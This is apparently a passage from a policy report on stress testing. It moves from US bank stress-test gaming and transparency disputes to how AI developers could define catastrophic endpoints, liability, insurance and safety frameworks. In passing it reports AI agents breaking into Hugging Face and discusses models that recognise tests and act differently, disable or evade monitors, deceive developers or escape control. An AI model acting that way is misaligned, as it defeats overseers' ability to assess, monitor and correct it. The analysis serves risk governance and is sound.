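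A test run entirely by the supervisor doesn't show whether the bank could do the work itself, so the largest US banks also have to run the Federal Reserve's scenario through their own models. Comparing the two sets of results can be more useful than either alone. If the supervisor expects a bank to lose £1 billion on property loans and the bank expects to lose £0.6 billion, someone has to find out whether the bank knows something about its borrowers that the supervisor doesn't, or whether its model underestimates losses.

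### Why US banks sued over the test

The dispute over the US test is mostly about money, because since 2020 each large bank's result has set its stress capital buffer. The buffer equals the fall in the CET1 ratio from its starting point to its lowest point, plus a year of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets. It can't be less than 2.5%.

In the property slump scenario, the invented bank's capital ratio fell 3.2 percentage points, from 12% to 8.8%. The US formula would add 0.4 points for £0.2 billion of dividends, making the bank's buffer 3.6%. If next year's test put the low point at 7.8%, the buffer would rise to 4.6% and the bank would need another £0.5 billion of capital, even if it had made no new loans.

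In December 2024 trade associations for the banks sued the Federal Reserve. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that its opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjustified results. They also made the legal argument that the Fed should publish models and scenarios that determine a capital requirement, and consider comments on them, before they take effect, as US agencies normally have to do with proposed rules.

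The Federal Reserve came to support publishing the models and gave further reasons for doing so. If everyone can see the models, people have less cause to suspect that officials steered the results. Academics and banks can find mistakes, and banks can also predict their requirements and plan their lending around them.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who worked on the 2009 test at the Treasury, has led the opposition. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, compared full publication to handing out exam questions in advance. A bank could buy more of the assets whose risks the models underestimate. If all banks did so, they would hold the same underestimated risks, and they might copy the official models instead of maintaining their own. In its proposal, the Federal Reserve calls this "model monoculture" and lists it as a cost.

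Barr also expects comments to push the models toward leniency, because banks will object when a model is too harsh and keep quiet when it is too lenient. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, argued that this shift had begun before any comments arrived. The proposed changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about 100 basis points, worth roughly $115 billion. The Federal Reserve replied that changes to its income model would largely offset the increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new income model would rely on the banks' own estimates of some income and expenses, which gives them a reason to be optimistic.

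He warned that published models become outdated. This had already happened with OFHEO's test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, though pressure from Congress may have contributed as much as publication did.

The proposal could also make scenarios easier to guess, because it includes written guides for choosing the figures. In a scenario, for example, the dollar normally rises by 15% against the euro, and officials can raise or lower that by up to ten percentage points, depending on what the dollar did in the previous year. A bank can read the guide, look up the exchange rate and make a fair guess at the next scenario.

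The Federal Reserve proposed two changes that should stop banks from rearranging their holdings at the last minute. The test would use balance sheets from 30 September, before the scenarios come out, instead of 31 December, so the figures would be three months older. For banks with large trading businesses, officials could apply a sudden market shock to holdings on any date in a full year, instead of a window of five months. The changes would do little about a bank that spends years building up loans whose risk the published models underestimate.

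The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, called worries about gaming "misplaced or significantly overstated". The Federal Reserve concluded that the benefits justified the costs, but this was a judgement call because, as Barr pointed out, the Fed did not try to estimate how much gaming would reduce capital.

Barr would rather stop using the test to set capital. Most banks would have a fixed buffer of 2.5%, and the biggest trading banks would have a higher one. The legal case for publishing the models would then disappear, and supervisors could try many scenarios without changing any bank's capital requirement. Barr acknowledges that a fixed buffer would reflect each bank's risk less closely. Supervisors could require individual banks to hold extra capital, but only in exceptional cases.

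### What applies now

| Date | What the Federal Reserve did or will do |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Proposed averaging each bank's results over two years |
| October 2025 | Published its full models and proposed yearly comment on scenarios and major model changes |
| February 2026 | Settled the 2026 scenarios after comment and froze the buffers |
| June 2026 | Published the 2026 results, which left the buffers unchanged |
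| September 2026 | Adopted both sets of changes, largely as proposed |
| 2027 | Can calculate new buffers, using models revised after comment |
| 2028 | Starts averaging |

As of December 2026, the new rules exist, but banks still hold the buffers that the Federal Reserve (2026) froze in February. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented because those buffers were out of date and several model changes had made the 2026 test milder. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, then reported that banks' combined capital fell by less in that test than in any other since the 2020 reform. That fits Barr's complaint about a milder test, but safer loans or a different scenario could also produce a smaller fall.

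鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, from a Chinese financial news site, gives the most detailed account of the final rules and describes another safeguard. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and only the larger loss will count, so preparing for one shock won't help a bank that loses more in the other. The Federal Reserve is also asking for comments on how it models non-interest income, which is part of the offset that Barr distrusted.

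The Federal Reserve expects the changes to make capital requirements about 50% less volatile. Averaging two years' results gives the same figure if results vary independently from year to year. When the invented bank's result rises from 3.6% to 4.6%, its buffer rises only to the average, 4.1%. If the next result is 3.6% again, the buffer stays at 4.1%. But when a result rises because the bank has actually become riskier, half of the buffer increase takes effect a year late.

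### Evidence of gaming

Gaming a stress test means improving the result without reducing the risk. A bank that sells its riskiest loans because they do badly in the test reduces its risk, which is what the supervisor wants.

The clearest example is the "macro hedge", a short-term contract that paid out in a deep recession much like the one in the test. Some US banks began using these contracts in the late 2010s. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. According to Barr, they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars until supervisors addressed the practice.

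Suppose the invented bank pays £5 million for a three-month contract that pays £500 million if share prices halve. In the test they do, so the bank's lowest CET1 ratio rises from 8.8% to 9.7%. Its buffer falls from 3.6% to 2.7%, and it can hold about £450 million less capital. In a real slump, shares might fall by 20% in the first three months and halve only a year later. The first contract would expire worthless, and a new one could by then be very expensive.

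Cornett and colleagues (2020), in *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, compared tested US banks with untested ones. The tested banks raised their capital ratios more than the untested banks did in the quarter whose figures the test used, then reversed the increase. The comparison helps rule out ordinary seasonal changes, but the tested banks are also much larger and may have other reasons to look safe on reporting dates.

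In *Modeling our stress away* (2024), Niepmann and Stebunovs studied the EU tests of 2014 and 2016, in which banks ran the supervisors' scenario through their own models. They separated the effect of the new scenario on projected loan losses from the effect of changes to the models. The model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks that the new scenario would have hurt most. Banks can have honest reasons to improve their models, but honest improvements wouldn't usually follow this pattern.

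There is also some evidence that banks' portfolios converge. Bräuning and Fillat, in *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks* (2019), found that the largest US banks' loans had become more alike since yearly testing began in 2011. Banks with poor results moved towards the portfolios of banks with good ones. Each bank spread its loans more widely, which is sensible, but they all did so in much the same way. This happened while the Federal Reserve kept most details of its models secret, so secrecy doesn't prevent convergence, and full publication could speed it up.

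Firms seem to game the three arrangements in different ways. A firm that runs its own test can change the model, as SVB did, while one that can't has to change what it holds, or appears to hold. That is usually more expensive, and it's easier to catch because it leaves traces in the firm's accounts.

### Pandemic and hurricane exercises

Government agencies run stress tests too, and often nobody outside the agency checks the results. *Stress Testing Governance* (Van Loo, 2022, Vanderbilt Law Review) counts any simulation of extreme conditions meant to find an organisation's breaking points as a stress test, including war games and airport emergency drills.

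In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services had hundreds of officials rehearse their response to a deadly pandemic that spread from China. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses, including confusion over which agency was in charge, and many remained when Covid-19 appeared months later. Officials had also rehearsed a hurricane striking New Orleans in July 2004, but they still hadn't finished the follow-up plans when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005.

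Both scenarios were well chosen, so more imaginative ones would not have helped much. Part of the problem was lack of time. A few months is enough to decide who is in charge of a pandemic response but not to build mask factories, and a year is enough to arrange buses for people without cars but not to rebuild a city's flood defences. A fair judgement of an exercise therefore depends on what people could have fixed in the time they had, and whether they fixed it.

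Van Loo argues that agencies left to themselves often design exercises that hide their failures, which spares them embarrassment but prevents learning. He wants laws that make agencies and important businesses run tests, with outside oversight, more imaginative scenarios and consequences for the results. Some laws already require exercises. Major US airports, for example, must hold a full-scale emergency drill at least every three years, but that deadline doesn't cover fixing the problems found in the drill.

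The evidence that simulations work is strongest for individuals, such as pilots and nurses. Van Loo cites a review of 26 experiments on flight simulators. It is harder to show that an exercise improves a whole organisation, partly because a disaster such as a hurricane can't be repeated for comparison.

### Turning a result into action

The 2009 US test led to action faster than almost any other exercise described here. Each of the ten banks with a published shortfall had to fill it by November or take the Treasury's money, and nine raised the money privately.

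Nobody has tested these four features separately, and the banks were also raising money as markets recovered, so the effect of each feature is unknown. Still, without an owner, each agency in a pandemic exercise can assume that another will buy the masks. Even a published result may change very little if a test has no consequence, as with the capital buffers in 2026.

Consequences also give firms a reason to game the test. A bank that could lose £500 million of dividends over a bad result will look for a better one, and rewriting an assumption is easier than changing the business. Penalising a firm for failing to fix a weakness on time, rather than for reporting it, can reduce this problem. A manager who finds a serious problem in March then faces no penalty unless it remains unfixed at the September deadline. This approach can't work for a test that directly sets capital, which is the best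 argument for Barr's proposal to separate the two.

The invented bank's reverse stress test found that it could run out of cash within two weeks of a rival's collapse. An entry in the minutes such as "management will consider funding options" would probably achieve nothing. A better entry would make the treasurer responsible for arranging to borrow £10 billion from the central bank by 30 June. If the treasurer missed that date, the bank would have to halve its £12 billion of short-term borrowing by the end of the year, even though this would cost more and help less. Someone outside the treasurer's department would then rerun the test, using the original assumptions as well as any new ones.

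Publishing the results requires more care here than in 2009, because announcing that a bank could run out of cash might start a run, and the invented bank has no Treasury promise behind it. The bank could tell its supervisor at once and the public after it has arranged the loan. The supervisor would need to hold it to a deadline for the public announcement, because a bank allowed to wait until the problem is fixed could otherwise delay indefinitely.

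## Defining failure when the harm falls outside the firm

Most of the serious harm a bank could do to other people would come from its own failure. Depositors couldn't reach their money, businesses would lose their lender and other banks would take losses. A supervisor who looks for ways a bank could fail is therefore also looking for most of the ways it could do serious damage. But an AI developer's models could kill people while the company stayed profitable, so a test that starts from a shortage of capital or a loss of market confidence could miss the developer's worst failures.

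### Four outcomes

| | Society is not badly harmed | Society is badly harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer survives** | A faulty model gives wrong answers for a week, and customers demand refunds | Criminals use a model to plan a chemical attack that kills 200 people. Nobody can prove how much the model helped, and the developer keeps its customers |
| **The developer fails** | Revenue falls, the developer can't pay for its computers, and a rival takes over its customers | A model disables hospital computers across a country, and the claims for damages exceed everything the developer owns |

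A reverse stress test that starts from insolvency covers only the scenarios in the bottom row. It might identify the fall in revenue and the hospital claims, but it would leave out the chemical attack, because the developer survives it.

Such a test also treats all disasters large enough to bankrupt the firm as equally bad. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they have invested. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion of assets and two ways to release a model. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage and the other $5 trillion, so the expected harms are $10 billion and $50 billion. If the developer has $500 billion of assets, its own expected loss is $5 billion either way, so its owners gain from choosing the more dangerous release if it is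 even slightly more profitable.

### Candidate endpoints

A developer therefore needs an endpoint that describes harm to other people. It should be measurable, traceable to a particular developer, early enough to act on, and broad enough to cover the catastrophes that matter. No single endpoint does well on all four criteria.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has the most precise legal threshold. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two results:

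- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property

The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Investors' losses from a fall in share prices don't count towards the $1 billion.

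A tester turns this into an endpoint by dropping the word "risk" and assuming the harm has happened. The chemical attack in the table would qualify if the model had given expert-level help and materially contributed to the deaths. A court could take years to decide whether the model materially contributed, but in a reverse stress test the tester can assume it did.

The EU has a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet their legal duties. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The list is broader than California's, but it sets no threshold for deaths or damage, so people who agree that manipulation is a risk could still disagree about whether it has already happened.

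Developers also have their own lists of catastrophic outcomes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies that 12 companies had published by December 2025. One outcome on Meta's list is the spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills. That outcome comes before any attack, so it leaves some time to act. But a company that tests only against its own list will miss any outcomes it left out, and the lists differ. Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's policy also covered manipulation and models that work against their developers' intentions.

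Finally, a tester can define failure as an intermediate event, such as the theft of a model's weights or the loss of the ability to stop every copy of a model from running. The developer can test this ability with a drill. Staff don't fully control a model if they can't shut it down within an hour on a Sunday night, even with the cloud companies' help.

| Endpoint | Measurable? | Attributable? | Early enough? | Complete? |
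|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's threshold | Yes, once the harm is known | Often disputed | No | Misses slow harm |
| The EU code's four risks | No, it sets no amounts | Depends on the event | Sometimes | The broadest of these |
| Developers' own lists | Partly, since "moderate skill" is vague | Usually | Often | Each list has gaps |
| Theft of weights | Yes, if the developer detects it | Yes | Yes | Misses misuse by ordinary customers |
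| Loss of the ability to withdraw a model | Yes, through drills | Yes | Yes | Misses harm done before anyone tries to withdraw it |

Even a developer can find it hard to tell that its own AI caused an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The known damage was minor, but a developer that needs a week to recognise its own agents could lose most of the time that an early endpoint is meant to provide.

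### Early and late endpoints

A late endpoint, such as the death of 51 people, is the harm everyone wants to prevent, but by the time anyone observes it, prevention has failed. An early endpoint, such as the theft of a model's weights, leaves time to act but may never lead to a catastrophe. Suppose thieves copy the weights on 1 March, the developer notices on 4 March, and an attack planned with the stolen model takes place on 1 July. With the theft as the endpoint, the developer and the police have almost four months to try to stop the attack.

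Theft can be a reasonable endpoint even if most thefts come to nothing. If one theft in 20 led to a disaster costing $10 billion, the expected harm from each theft would be $500 million. A $100 million response that halved the danger would be worth paying for after every theft, even though 19 of the 20 would have been harmless.

SB 53 loses this advantage in its definition of weight theft. In AGORA's text of the law, the theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident", which developers have to report, only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer qualifies before anyone is hurt, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The European Commission's code defines the theft of weights, by a person or by the model itself, without requiring any injury. A stress tester should use the European definition, because a theft is most useful as a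 warning before anyone has been hurt.

Early and late endpoints work better together. The tester fixes a late endpoint, writes several routes to it and checks which early events appear in them. Suppose a team writes ten routes to an endpoint of more than 50 deaths. Someone steals the model's weights in three routes, the developer can't withdraw the model in four, and one route includes both events. Those two early endpoints would give a warning on six routes. The other four might involve a paying customer misusing the ordinary service, and the developer would need some other warning sign for them.

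Banks already use endpoints that come before failure. The ECB's target of a 300-basis-point loss of capital left most banks well short of it, but banks have a long record linking lost capital to failure. Nobody has a similar record linking stolen model weights to deaths, so the developer has to explain the link in each scenario.

### Slow, shared and permanent harm

In November 2025 seven families sued AI developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). If chatbots contributed to 100 separate suicides in a year, the total would be twice the 50 deaths specified in SB 53, but it wouldn't meet the law's threshold because the deaths didn't arise from a single incident.

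A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, adds up harm over 12 months. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or $1 billion of property damage. Significant disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, even if nobody dies. A stress tester can use the same yearly total whether or not any state adopts the bill. But a yearly total can't measure harm that has no obvious unit, such as a gradual loss of people's ability to tell truth from manipulation. To test for that, a tester would have to pick an observable event, such as a court annulling an election because of AI-generated deception.

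Harm spread across developers can also go uncounted. The bill adds up deaths separately for each developer, so if two companies' models each caused 60 deaths in a year, neither would reach 100. It makes developers jointly liable when they worked on the same model in turn, for example when one company trained it and another modified it, but this doesn't cover harm from independent models interacting. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for many such harms under current law, because it would be hard to show which model caused what. A supervisor could set an endpoint for the whole industry and ask every developer how its models might contribute, much as Lloyd's gives all its syndicates the same hurricane scenario.

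For irreversible harm, the endpoint should be the last moment when people could still prevent it. Counting the damage afterwards is of little use if it can't be undone and is still growing. When a developer publishes a model's weights, that moment is the day of release, because anyone can keep a copy and the developer can't withdraw it. The developer therefore has to run the test before release and assume that somebody will eventually use every capability the model has.

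### Strict liability

Lawmakers could make the developer pay for the harm instead of changing the endpoint. A catastrophe would then threaten the firm's survival, and an ordinary test of its finances would reveal that risk. A developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful under strict liability, but only if it failed to take reasonable care under negligence. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that people still dispute which rule should apply to AI agents, and that several firms may share responsibility for the same harm.

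The model bill would impose strict liability for catastrophes. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, or use a contract to pass the liability to its customers. If it released a model's weights, it would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those that other people caused with modified copies. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) argues that other ultrahazardous activities are already subject to strict liability.

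Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability gives a firm little reason to take further precautions once a disaster would bankrupt it anyway. In one of his examples, a developer has $5 billion of assets and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion. The first three columns below use his figures, and the rest follow from them:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to society | Firm's expected loss under strict liability | Firm's total cost |
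|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $50m | **$60m** |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $25m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $0.2bn | $5m | $205m |

The basic programme is best for the firm, but society does best with the comprehensive one, which costs $150 million more than the advanced programme and prevents another $800 million of expected harm.

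Negligence can improve on this. If courts would clear a firm that had the advanced programme, that programme would cost the firm $50 million in total, less than the $60 million for the basic one. But on Ramakrishnan's figures, no liability rule could make the $200 million comprehensive programme pay for itself, because the most the firm can expect to lose is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million. The incentive to choose that programme is therefore too weak, though Ramakrishnan argues that under negligence it is significant. A richer firm would have more to lose, but the same problem arises whenever the possible harm is much larger than the firm's assets.

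Liability can also discourage stress testing, because a reverse stress test is a written account of how a company's product could kill people. Ramakrishnan warns that such records help plaintiffs show that a company knew about a danger, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against writing one. Strict liability would only partly solve this, because punitive damages would still depend on what the company knew. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers investigate their risks. A legal duty to run the test would at least stop a firm from limiting its liability by not investigating.

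### Insurance

An insurer can charge careless firms more, inspect their safeguards and refuse to cover them. But insurance also weakens a firm's own reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for the harm. The net effect depends on whether the insurer's inspections increase care more than the coverage reduces it.

Little insurance covers the worst AI risks, so insurance can have little effect on them. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, finds that existing policies probably cover most of the smaller harms seen so far, such as copyright violations, but almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) raises the concern that insurers are pulling back further. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster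 could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity.

Trout estimates that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company. That would help victims of a small developer a great deal, but it would add much less for victims of Alphabet or Microsoft, which each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. For the largest companies, the main benefit would have to come from the inspections.

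He therefore proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes only, ideally from a mutual insurer that the major developers own together. The developers would have good reason to inspect one another and the expertise to do it. A developer couldn't meet the requirement through its own captive insurer, because the risk would stay with the developer.

Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes a liability scheme for AI developers modelled on the one for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable up to a fixed cap, they alone would be liable, and they would have to carry insurance. Bankruptcy already caps what a developer pays, so setting the legal cap well above what the firm could pay, and requiring insurance, would leave more money for victims than there is now.

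### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers proposes the same for AI. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the money goes to pay for the damage and the investors lose it.

The bond contract has to define the disaster, so its authors face the same choice as a stress tester:

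| Trigger | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Accurate about who was responsible | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to resources above a set limit | Fast | The event may not lead to a catastrophe |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | No argument over which developer was at fault | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones |

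One compromise is to set the money aside when the measurable event occurs and pay it out after a court confirms liability. That secures the funds early, though victims still have to wait.

The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Because the risk is so uncertain, they would want an extra four to six times that amount:

yearly return = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

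If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million, which is at most half of the property damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. According to the proposal, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but that would still be small compared with the disasters that worry people most.

The bonds could still affect safety if each developer's payments depended on an independent rating of its safeguards. But a severe AI disaster would probably also make AI shares fall, so investors might lose on both at once and demand a higher return. The proposal suggests that if nobody bought the bonds, the risk was higher than developers thought, but it could equally be that investors didn't understand the trigger.

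### Losses too large for anyone to pay

All of these proposals face the objection that no company could pay for the largest catastrophes. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. According to Trout, US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which is 7% of that estimate.

Friedman responds with the shared liability described earlier, in which rival developers cover what the developer responsible for the harm can't pay. Each rival would pay in proportion to its riskiness. If $60 billion were left unpaid and one rival accounted for 30% of the rivals' combined risk, it would owe $18 billion. Reducing its share to 20% would save it $6 billion. However, he suggests estimating riskiness from figures such as computing power and AI revenue, which mostly measure size. A large, careful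 developer could therefore pay more than a small, reckless one, and would save little by becoming safer.

Sharing liability among companies also raises the limit on what they can pay without removing it. Ten companies that could each pay $500 billion would cover less than a third of $16 trillion, and their shares would probably lose much of their value in the disaster. Liability could not work at all for an event that killed everyone, because no one would be left to bring a claim.

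A better reply is that the money doesn't have to cover the whole loss to change how a developer behaves. Trout argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of the largest ones, if their causes are related. That is plausible for the theft of model weights, but less so for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control.

He also suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums in advance, much like a tax on risk. It could collect these even if it could never pay the full claim. But as with the radiological bomb in Atlanta, nobody knows the probability needed to set the premium. A reverse stress test can start without that probability, as long as its endpoint is stated in deaths and damage rather than in what the developer would have to pay.

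## What AI developers do now and what has been proposed

Defining a catastrophe by its deaths and damage is only useful if somebody works back from it to the causes. Most AI developers instead start by deciding which abilities would make a model dangerous, then test each new model for those abilities and add safeguards if it has them. Meta starts from the catastrophe. Several researchers have proposed methods even closer to banks' tests, though they rarely call them stress tests.

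### Capability thresholds

METR compared 12 safety policies and listed capability thresholds first among their common elements. A capability threshold is the level of a particular ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards.

Suppose a developer writes 200 hard questions about making chemical weapons and sets its threshold at 60%, the score specialist chemists get. A model that scores 45% goes on sale with ordinary safeguards, but one that scores 65% needs both filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security for its weights.

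A developer can measure a model's capability score before release without estimating the probability of an attack. But the score alone doesn't establish how much danger the model adds. A model that scores 65% may add little if attackers can't get the ingredients, while one that scores 45% may be enough for attackers who already have a chemist. A capability threshold works much like the trigger in a bank's recovery plan. It sets the point at which people should act, but someone still has to work out which threat they are responding to.

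### Meta's outcomes-led framework

Meta (2025) argued for starting from the outcomes people want to prevent rather than from a model's abilities. The same ability can be used for good or harm, so a developer that looks only at abilities may overstate the risk. The outcomes to prevent also stay much the same even as abilities change with every model.

The current version is Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It came out in April 2026, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as significantly updated and more rigorous. It keeps the outcomes-led method, which has four steps:

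1. Name a catastrophic outcome.
2. Work out "threat scenarios", the causal routes that could lead to it.
3. List the abilities and tendencies a model would need for each route.
4. Test whether the model has them.

One of the outcomes is large-scale casualties or financial loss after an AI automatically finds and exploits unknown flaws in popular software. In the threat scenario, the AI uses much less money or time to find flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. Developers would therefore test whether an AI can find and exploit flaws in large, real programs.

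The two versions differ in ways that matter to anyone who wants to copy the method:

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Main question about the model | Would it "uniquely enable" a threat scenario? | Could it "substantially contribute" to one? |
| What a threat scenario covers | One essential part of the route | The whole route, as far as possible |
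| Response at the "critical" level | Stop development if Meta can't reduce the risk | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels |

The new question is stricter because a model can contribute substantially to an attack without uniquely enabling it. For example, if two companies sell equally capable models, an attacker could use either. Meta still uses the older wording in part of its definition of the critical level. The promised response has become less definite, because "acceptable levels" is more open to interpretation than "stop".

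The change to assessing whole routes fixes a weakness in the old reasoning. In 2025, Meta argued that if its model couldn't enable an essential part of the route, the model couldn't be used to cause the catastrophe. That is true only if every route includes that part. If the part is making a nerve agent, for example, the argument doesn't cover attackers who steal the agent instead.

For loss of control, Meta starts from the failure of controls that many routes to catastrophe would have to get past, rather than from a list of catastrophes, because it thinks many of them can't be foreseen. In one of its two outcomes, the company can no longer judge a model's safety before deployment, perhaps because the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. In the other, it can no longer monitor a model in use, because the model disables the monitors or learns to avoid them. Both are early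 endpoints, like the theft of a model's weights, and leave time to act.

Meta includes an outcome only if it meets four criteria. It must be catastrophic, impossible at present without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be plausible, meaning people can trace a route to it and simulate part of that route. The criteria keep the work manageable, but the plausibility criterion allows a team to drop an outcome because it can't think of a route to it. This partly restores an excuse that reverse stress tests were designed to remove. Meta acknowledges that it can't anticipate every scenario, and it handles gradual harms through other processes.

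Meta's method also falls short of a reverse stress test in how it treats safeguards. Its staff first assess the model without them and then judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The FSA asked firms for scenarios in which the business failed even after every available management action. The equivalent for Meta would be to assume that the attack happened with all the safeguards in place, then ask how. Possible answers include a filter that works badly in some languages, stolen weights, or a manager who approved a release in a hurry. An assessment of whether the safeguards are adequate may miss causes like the hurried approval.

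### What the EU code requires

The EU's voluntary code for AI developers lists four systemic risks. For each systemic risk it identifies, a developer that signs the code must write scenarios, then model how the harm could come about, and then estimate its probability and severity.

In the last step, the developer can give a probability distribution, a score such as "moderate", or a cell in a risk matrix. It could therefore write ten careful scenarios and still finish with the kind of grid in which the invented bank's property collapse scored a 5. It could also write all ten by working forward from what its model can do, because these duties don't require it to assume a failure and work back.

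Developers that sign have to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones.

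### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 on every criterion:

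| | Median | Best practice from all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

Governance has the most room for quick improvement, since companies can copy one another and older industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Risk analysis is harder to improve because even the companies' best practices combined score only 39%, which leaves no good example to copy.

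Most of the 12 companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody has identified yet, which is the main purpose of a reverse stress test. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a model had passed a stress test.

The scores measure companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The benchmark also comes from a framework that SaferAI's staff helped write, so a company with a different but sensible approach could score badly. Still, the gap between 18% and 54% doesn't depend much on whether the benchmark is right, because other AI companies had already made all the missing commitments.

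The ratings came out before Meta's new framework, which creates a Director of Alignment and Risk. The new role might raise Meta's governance score, but the director reports to the Chief AI Officer, and the two of them assign a model's risk level and decide whether to approve its release. A bank would normally want someone independent of the release decision to check the risk level.

### Dark speculation

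In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose splitting the work between people who write catastrophe scenarios and people who quantify them. They start from the premise that analysts can't give a probability to an event nobody has thought of. They divide catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows".

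Events can only move from unknown towards observed. An attack leaves the unknown class when somebody imagines it or when it happens. Waiting would eventually reveal every possible catastrophe, but only by letting each one occur. People write scenarios to move events out of the unknown class before they happen.

In each round of the procedure, an agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes a detailed scenario for one catastrophe. Experienced underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, then estimate how often it would happen and what it would cost. The agency adds their figures to those for events that have occurred, publishes the scenario and the new total, and starts again.

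The exercise is modeled on the US Treasury's annual terrorism question to insurers, but the Treasury asks only about losses. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system closes. Details like these let an underwriter estimate medical costs and lost business, which nobody could do from a description as vague as "AI helps terrorists".

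The mathematics comes from insurance. Catastrophes arrive at random, at an average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. For each kind of event:

expected yearly loss = average number of events a year × average loss per event

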